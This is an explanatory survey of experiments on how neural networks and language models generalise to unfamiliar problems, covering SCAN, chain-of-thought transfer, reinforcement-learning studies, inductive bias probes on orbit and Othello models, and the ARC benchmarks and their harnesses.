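In a controlled transfer experiment, researchers choose the training data themselves instead of guessing what a developer used. They train a model on some kinds of problem and test it on others, so they know which problems are new to the model. Test problems can be new in several ways.

| What is new | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
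| The combination of known parts | Adding fractions, and solving equations with whole numbers | Solving an equation with fractions |
| The size | Adding three-digit numbers | Adding eight-digit numbers |
| The method | Adding short lists of numbers one at a time | Adding every whole number up to a million, which calls for a formula |

Researchers can control everything a model is trained on if they train it from scratch, but such a model is usually small and has learned nothing outside their data. A pretrained model is more like the systems people use, but its training data may already have included the "new" problems.

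### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English paired with sequences of actions. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" means RTURN JUMP four times. They trained recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, to translate commands into actions. They tried 180 network configurations and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

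| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands for other actions | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3 |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands for other actions | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2 |

The random split was easy because most test commands joined familiar phrases. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but each half appeared 83 times in the training set.

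The gap between "turn left" and "jump" has a similar explanation. Commands such as "walk left" also produce the action LTURN, so the networks saw it in many contexts, while JUMP appeared only by itself. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might have had no evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network could generalise, but it needed many more examples than a learner who had grasped that "twice" applies to any action would need.

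The errors on "turn left" suggest that even a high score did not come from a general rule. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined most closely, the network followed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Some failures on the longer sequences came from stopping too early. When the researchers forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

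A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Loula and colleagues, including Lake and Baroni, that criticised the original tests and instead used new combinations of familiar words. For instance, a network might be trained on commands containing "jump", "right" and "around", but not on "jump around right". The networks did considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine words by rule.

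### Practice at using new words

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack systematicity, the ability that lets someone who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" understand "jump twice". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that a network could acquire this ability if it practiced it during training.

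Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 tiny invented languages. Each language came with study examples and questions that used its words in new combinations. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The same words had different meanings in other languages, so the network had to work out each language from its examples rather than memorise what the words meant.

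Lake and Baroni then froze the network's parameters and tested it and 25 people on the same new language, with 14 study examples and ten questions. People answered 80.7% correctly and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are similar partly because the training answers included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. When the network gave its most probable answer every time, it got everything right. These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

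Similar training also reduced the error rate on the "jump" test in SCAN to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network with ordinary training. But the network got every item wrong when the test required longer action sequences than those in training. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS.

The experiment refutes the claim that a standard network cannot learn to combine words systematically, but it does not show that ordinary training on text teaches this. Although the test language was new to the network, the network had practised working out new languages from a few examples. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the new task resembles the practised ones, and they had not tested it on the full complexity of natural language.

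### Written reasoning about strings of letters

Current language models often write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this carries over to new problems. They trained models from scratch to change strings of letters in two steps and write the result of each step. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

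| Test problems | Both the working and the answer correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The same pair of operations as in training | 100 |
| A new pair made of two trained operations | 0.01 |
| A pair with one trained and one untrained operation | 0 |
| A pair of untrained operations | 0 |

The second row is the most informative. Training from scratch gives a model no information about an operation that was left out of the training data, so any learner would have failed in the last two rows.

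The models' written steps also show how they failed. In one test, the training data included every pair of operations except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that pair, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to copying the most similar pair from training. In another test, the models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right, because the order does not affect the result, but their written steps were always wrong. Anyone scoring only the answers would have concluded that the models had learned to follow the new order.

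Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed with three or five letters, often because they added or removed letters to make the length four. Models trained on problems with a single number of steps failed when that number changed. Small changes to the prompt also lowered accuracy, especially those to the letters or the names of the operations.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside its training data. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form is:

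expected test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + an allowance for limited data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The theorem sets an upper limit on error, which the actual error need not reach. If no test problem could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem then allows anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure, so the case for a mirage depends on the experiments.

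Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters on artificial data and found similar failures at every size. They report similar trends in two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned on the same kind of data. These results make small model size a less likely explanation for the failures, but the training was still extremely narrow. Training on three pairs of operations does little to encourage a model to learn each operation as a separate part that it can reuse. Lake and Baroni's invented languages did encourage this, and their network generalised much better with only 1.4 million parameters.

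Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not capture the variety of natural language. They found that fine-tuning on a tiny share of the missing problems, about 0.015% of the data, quickly fixed the failures, which suggests that the models had already learned much of what they needed.

### Harder, combined and unconventional mathematics

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on competition-style mathematics with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 40 programs to generate problems and trained the model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. They took the names of their three types of generalisation from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

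| Type | Example of training | Example of test | Effect on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count them in a 12-sided polygon | Gains in most areas, from large to slight |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers, and find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | None for this pair, and little for most others |
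| Transformative | Count the words that some letters can form, case by case | Count them by subtracting the impossible words from a larger total | Accuracy usually stayed near zero |

Gains on problems harder than those in training varied by subject. On logic puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels of difficulty and by 53 at a harder one. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and by 8 at the harder one. Gains also shrank as the test problems got harder. When the model trained on the two easiest levels of finding common divisors, its accuracy rose from 6% to 10% on level 3 but stayed at 3% on level 5. Training on levels 1 to 4 did not raise accuracy on level 5 either.

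In the compositional tests, the model learned many of the separate skills well. For instance, training raised its accuracy on rotated polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%. On problems that combined skills, the largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, for pairs of closely related skills. These gains mostly shrank when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a similar one.

Combining the skills can require more than using one after the other, however. One test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factorise as follows:

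x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x³ − 1)(x² + 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² − 4)(x² + 1)

The answer is x² + 1. The related training problem asks for a polynomial's real roots, but x² + 1 has none. A solver who listed the real roots of both polynomials, 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, would find no root in common. A model that fails such a problem may be unable to combine skills, or the problem may need something neither skill includes.

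The transformative tests have a similar weakness, since a problem that needs an unusual method is often harder for people too. Their most striking result avoids this weakness because it compares accuracy on the same problems before and after training. After training, the model's accuracy on unconventional questions about the rank of a matrix fell from 70% to 40%, while its accuracy on conventional ones rose by 56 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that training had entrenched the familiar method.

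### Uneven gains within one formal system

Transfer can be uneven even when every problem follows the same rules. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. All 12 of their tasks use the same formal system of arguments, and a program checks the answers. Six tasks require analysis, such as deciding which claims stand. In the other six, the model must construct something, such as a new rule that defeats a chosen claim.

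| Problems not used in training | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 tasks | 20.4 | 53.3 | 32.9 |
| Construction tasks | 24.4 | 80.0 | 55.6 |
| Analysis tasks | 16.4 | 26.6 | 10.2 |
| Untrained combinations of task and level, up to level 12 | 15.5 | 45.2 | 29.6 |
| Levels 13 to 15, above any in training | 6.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |

The last two rows show that the model learned more than the particular settings it practised. But it improved much less at analysing existing arguments than at constructing new ones, even though constructing a successful argument seems to depend on that analysis. This may be because the checker accepts any construction that works, while an analysis usually has to match the program's own. The model could have learned constructions that often succeed without understanding the whole set of arguments much better.

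Scores on 13 outside benchmarks changed little, by between −0.8 and 5.4 points. They rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 points on LogicNMR, two tests with explicitly stated rules and exceptions, but were already above 92% on both. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but much of it came from the trained model running out of space less often. On the questions that both versions finished, the gain was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance.

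The experiment covers one model and one training run. Deveci and colleagues also chose the training problems partly based on where the model already had some success before training. The combinations left out of training may therefore differ in difficulty as well as novelty, which makes the 29.6-point gain harder to interpret.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new methods

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning of this kind gives a model new methods or makes it use existing ones more often. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises the dispute. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the same models before this training when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but often worse when allowed many. This suggests that training had "sharpened" existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2025),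 however, found that models could learn to combine existing skills.

The number of attempts matters because even an unreliable model will usually succeed eventually. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raised its success rate to 90% would hardly change that chance. But if capability means reliable success, the model would have gained a great deal, even if it had learned no new method.

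Some experiments do find transfer to larger problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models generalised to more numbers and to expressions with structures not used in training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

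Other results suggest that this kind of transfer requires some relevant earlier training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Models that knew the separate skills but had seen no chains did not improve. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills transferred only weakly to tasks that also needed an untrained operation, such as splitting a set of points along one dimension.

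A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward a method only if the model sometimes succeeds with it. In ArgGYM, the model earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 training attempts at one type of construction problem, and it never solved that type when tested afterwards. This would explain why training can extend chains the model has already begun to master yet fail to produce a first chain. It doesn't resolve the conflict with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose models may have had some earlier practice at combining skills.

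Pang and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that a model can also learn a good method and abandon it on harder problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code for a function and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. Suppose a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. To produce 21, the first digit must be 2 or 7 and the second 1 or 6, so 26 and 71 are both correct. A solver can derive these answers from the function or guess whole inputs and check them one by one.

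After reinforcement learning on 18 functions, the model scored about 90% on six others when the outputs were of familiar length and it had to give two answers. Its score stayed above 80% when it had to give three to six answers but fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the input. Another language model classified the trained model's written reasoning and judged that it derived its answers in 85% of cases on the familiar kind of problem, but in fewer than half on each of the three hardest test sets. In most failures, the trained model listed guesses until it reached its length limit.

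Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with only one correct answer. The hardest tests asked for several answers, so the added problems resembled them less than the original ones did. Even so, the second model used derivation almost twice as often as the first on the harder problems and solved many more of them, with similar accuracy on the familiar ones.

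## Fine-tuning on a new task to see what a model has learned

Researchers can also fine-tune a model briefly to find out what its earlier training taught it. A small set of new examples usually fits many rules, so the rule a model adopts depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to prefer. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model has learned a particular world model, an account of how some part of the world works.

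Suppose a counter starts at position 1 in a row of numbered positions, and a model reads only the list of its moves. "Right" and "right, left, right" are different lists, but both leave the counter at position 2. The position is the state, which is everything about the past that affects what can happen next. If the model has learned to track the position, it should give the same answer for both lists in any new task that depends on position, even if it has seen the answer for only one of them.

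### Two scores for respecting and distinguishing states

In an inductive bias probe, researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on a few inputs with those labels. They record its predictions on other inputs, then start again from the original model with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times, with 100 examples each time.

A state that does not appear in the examples has no right answer, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It compares the model's predictions for pairs of inputs:

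R-IB = share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction

D-IB = share of different-state pairs that receive different predictions

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Both are averages over all the fine-tuned copies.

Of four lists of moves, "right" and "right, left, right" end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" end at position 3. Each position is assigned one of two labels, which gives four equally likely assignments. The table shows two imaginary models' predictions for the four lists, in the order above.

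| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | Model that uses the position | Model that always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0 |

The model that uses the position cannot score above about 0.5 on D-IB, because two states receive the same random label half the time, and a model that fits the labels must then give both the same prediction. It could score higher only by contradicting its training examples.

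Neither score is enough alone, because the model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, and a model that guessed at random would match the ideal D-IB of 0.5 with an R-IB of only 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model, so the D-IB values below can exceed 0.5.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

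The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the coordinates of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The model predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

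In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. Because the outputs were continuous, they measured how close pairs of predictions were. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that was given the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

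They also tested one physical quantity directly, the gravitational force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the true force vectors at 1% of the points in the orbits of the sun's eight planets, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. An oracle given the same number of examples predicted them well, so the examples were enough for a learner that had the state.

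Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They gave it two true values from each test system, which made it easier to account for constants such as the masses. Next they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of test points, which they called galaxies. Each sample produced a different formula, including these two:

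F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

In the first formula, the force doesn't depend on distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same test set, so the formulas may differ because the search was unstable. If no short formula fits the predictions well, small differences between samples can change which one the search selects. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they followed five other laws.

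The model may have failed because the planets in these simulations were so much lighter than their suns that the planets' masses had almost no effect on the orbits. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range. It did no better, and the search on its predictions found F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The researchers also used the probe on two problems with a finite number of states, the lattice problem and the board game Othello. The lattice problem is the counter on a line, with two to five positions. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The model reads the list of squares played, and the state is the resulting board. The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, using 20 million games for Othello. The networks' top predictions were always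 legal on the five-position line. For Othello, the paper's detailed results show that more than 99% were legal, though its main text gives about 90%.

| Network | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
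| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores on the line were high with few positions and fell as the researchers added more. Vafa and colleagues say that all the networks did worse on Othello, but this is true only of D-IB; four of the five had a higher R-IB on Othello than on the five-position line. The last two rows are stronger evidence. Learning to predict Othello moves left the transformer's R-IB about the same and lowered its D-IB, so pretraining made it more likely to treat different boards alike.

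One explanation is that the networks group boards by their legal moves. To predict a legal move, a network only needs to know which squares are open to the player, and many different boards allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues split D-IB by whether two boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and every other network also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole board, its boards often had tiles in the wrong places but still allowed the right legal moves.

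But pretraining did teach the networks something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues separately fine-tuned them to judge which colour had more tiles. The transformer reached 95.6% accuracy with pretraining and 75.4% without it. Pretraining also helped every network on two other questions about the board. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these questions, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and were based on at most ten networks.

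The probe's results also depend on how researchers fine-tune the model. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's Othello scores were 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB. With 500 examples, they were 0.58 and 0.85. Comparing two models is therefore fair only if both receive the same fine-tuning, and a single score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was fine-tuned.

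### Reading the board from the model's activations

Other researchers have probed a model's activations for the Othello board, as He and colleagues did for grammar. A probing classifier can succeed on a model that fails the inductive bias probe, because the model may not use everything a classifier can decode. The inductive bias probe shows whether the model relies on the board when it learns something new.

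For example, a model might keep a complete record of the moves, and a classifier could recover some facts about the board from that record. The classifier's success can also depend on how the researcher describes the board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues in which the results changed when the labels for each square depended on whose turn it was. R-IB and D-IB avoid this problem because they depend only on whether two inputs lead to the same board.

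A model could represent the board and still score poorly on the inductive bias probe. Fine-tuning adjusts whichever features reduce the error most easily, so the model may learn the random labels from something else, such as the last few moves. A poor score still suggests that the model will generalise badly from a few examples of a new task that depends on the board.

### Why the orbit model may have failed

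In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had trained it. They varied how the model received coordinates, how much noise the training data contained and how many earlier positions the model could use.

The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. The tokens for neighbouring positions start training with unrelated representations, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues could read the coordinates from the original model's token representations with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points, from which it would be hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

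In smaller experiments with simple waves, they measured how this internal map depends on the amount of training data, D, and the number of different tokens, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of tokens requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Giving the model continuous coordinates removes the need for a map, but small prediction errors then build up and can send the planet into the sun. Adding moderate noise to the positions during training largely prevented this. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens for every amount of data tested.

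These changes were not enough to lead the model to Newton's account. Whether it learned that account depended on how many earlier positions it could use. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of a model's activations, to look for forces and for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse.

| Quantity read from the activations | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
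|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to predict the next one because, over a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions can hardly be accurate without computing something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate predictions over long periods, so training to predict orbits did not favor computing forces.

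The original failure is therefore poor evidence that transformers cannot represent Newtonian forces. More likely, a model can predict orbits accurately without representing forces when its input covers a long stretch of the orbit. But Liu and colleagues did not confirm this with the original test. They describe the earlier result as a failure to represent forces internally, but Vafa and colleagues had tested how the model adapts to new tasks. A model might fail that test even if forces can be read from its internal state. Liu and colleagues also used simpler simulations, with one planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and a single time interval.

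In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbit models on 25 true force vectors per orbit. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A model with ordinary next-token training averaged 0.337 over 16 cases. Another model, trained on positions relative to the star and on how its own representation of each body should change over time, averaged 0.544 and did better in 13 of the 16 cases. It also did better on orbits around a star with twice the mass, averaging 0.413 compared with 0.271.

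These results come from a single pretraining run of each model, and a score of 0.544 is still far from correct. The direction of the force depends only on where the two bodies are, so getting it right would not show that a model had learned how the force changes with mass and distance. Christou and colleagues also found that better forecasts did not guarantee better learning of forces. Training a model to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, made its predicted orbits more accurate, but this training had mixed effects on learning forces across five runs.

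### Whether the orbit results apply to large language models

None of these experiments shows whether large language models have a Newtonian inductive bias. The orbit models were trained on coordinates alone, while a language model's training data also includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with three commercial language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five simulated solar systems, they listed 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked the model for the rest without saying that the numbers were forces.

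Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those for the orbit model. But the models had to recognise the unnamed quantity and write out hundreds of numbers in one answer, so they could have failed even if they had learned the relevant physics. A second prompt that called the quantity a force would have shown whether the models failed to recognise it or to calculate it. Liu and colleagues did not test language models.

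### Training on one altered sentence

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) apply a similar idea to language models, using a single training example. They fine-tune a model to make one deliberate mistake, then measure which other sentences the mistake spreads to. If the model represents two sentences as instances of the same pattern, a change to one should affect the other. The method's name can be confusing, because they perturb the model rather than the test item.

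For example, they can train a model to expect the meaningless word "glam" in place of "duck" in "A duck quacks". If this also makes "glam" more likely in "The duck led her ducklings", but not where "duck" means to lower one's head, the model distinguishes the two meanings. They measure the effect with a log odds ratio:

transfer = log(odds of the wrong word after training / odds before training)

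The odds are the probability of the wrong word divided by the probability of the right one. If they rise from 0.01 to 0.05, the transfer is log 5, or about 1.6. Training takes only one to five steps. In the grammar experiment described next, it hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

That experiment used filler-gap sentences, in which a word or phrase near the beginning fills an empty place, or gap, later on. In "I know who the man liked", "who" fills the gap after "liked". Rozner and Shain used seven types, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Linguists disagree about how much these types have in common. The researchers trained the model to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop, which is a mistake because "who" already fills the gap. They then tested whether the model made the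 same kind of mistake in other types, such as continuing "Who the man liked" with "it" instead of "was".

They repeated this on 13 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Training step | Effect of a change to one filler-gap sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none on other sentences |
| 512 | About the same on sentences with and without a gap, and strongest where they shared possible next words |
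| 2,000 | Larger on sentences with a gap |
| 143,000 (end of training) | Larger on sentences with a gap, by 0.90 on the log odds scale |

Similar wording could produce such transfer without any shared grammar, so the experiment included several controls. Rozner and Shain scored different words in each test from those they had used to train the mistake, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating "him". They also paired each test sentence with a nearly identical one without a gap. For "Who the man liked", the control was "That the man liked", where "it" is a correct continuation. They scored the same two possible next words for both sentences in a pair, so subtracting the effect on the control removed the influence of those words.

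This is a stricter comparison than the one in Boguraev and colleagues' earlier study of the same sentences. One of that study's controls tested whether a verb agreed with its subject, as in "is" or "are". That control shared no possible next words with some filler-gap types, so low transfer to it could reflect different vocabulary instead of different grammar. Rozner and Shain also chose their training settings partly to separate filler-gap sentences from these older controls. They did not use the sentences without a gap to make that choice, which makes the 0.90 difference more convincing.

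Another experiment shows that training can reduce the influence of surface similarity. The ending "-er" makes a noun in "teacher" and a comparison in "taller". In RoBERTa-large with random parameters, a change to one word affected another only if they shared a token, whatever the ending meant. In the trained model, this transfer averaged 1.73 between words with the same kind of ending and almost zero between words with different kinds.

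In the filler-gap experiment, many of the sentences with a gap contain "who", while their controls have "that" or another word, so subtraction does not remove the effect of the word "who" itself. Transfer between different types was strongest among those that use question words, and weakest when it involved sentences such as "Actually, the boy the man liked", which have none. But the effect did not depend entirely on repeating one question word, because it was still 0.77 between sentences about people and sentences about things, where "who" often becomes "what". It was 1.04 to 1.36 when both were about people or both were about things. Transfer between types that use no question word would be a cleaner test of whether the model has learned one pattern for all seven types.

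## Testing finished systems on unfamiliar tasks

Unlike researchers who choose the training data, outsiders who test a commercial model usually cannot check which problems are new to it. They have to argue that a task is new, usually by keeping the test questions private, inventing new tasks, or making a familiar puzzle so large that its solution is unlikely to be in the training data.

None of these arguments is complete. A company that has never seen the private questions may still have trained its model on public ones of the same type. Newly invented tasks may also be harder than the old ones. A very large puzzle often needs a very long answer, which a model can get wrong for reasons unrelated to novelty.

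### Three generations of ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a prominent attempt to make every question require a new rule. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 with 1,000 puzzles. He published 800 and kept 200 hidden for testing AI systems, as *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid from before a change and one from after. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

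*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle in which every grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output, and the solver has to work out which colour goes with which position. People see the colours, but language models usually receive numbers, with 0 for black and 5 for grey. If the grey cells run from top right to bottom left, the model receives the rows 0 0 5, 0 5 0 and 5 0 0.

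ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, has introduced two successors. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 has turn-based games without instructions, so the player must find out how each game works and what its goal is.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original) | 54%, best entry in the 2024 contest | 88%, pre-release version of o3, soon after the contest |
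| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, o3, May 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, best model at its release, March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, with the Standard harness |

According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the two ARC-AGI-1 scores come from different hidden sets of 100 puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, not only on the share of games it solves. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

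The first scores on each new test are the clearest evidence about transfer, because developers have had little chance to train on the new format. Success on ARC-AGI-1 carried over poorly to ARC-AGI-2, though the new puzzles were also harder. Later rises are less clear evidence, since developers by then had public examples to train on. A high score on hidden games is still good evidence that a model can learn the rules of new games of this kind. ARC Prize declines to call Astra artificial general intelligence in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

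### How much the harness contributes

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of this low score to the harness, the code that ran the model. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them.

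OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games in two setups. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

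| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

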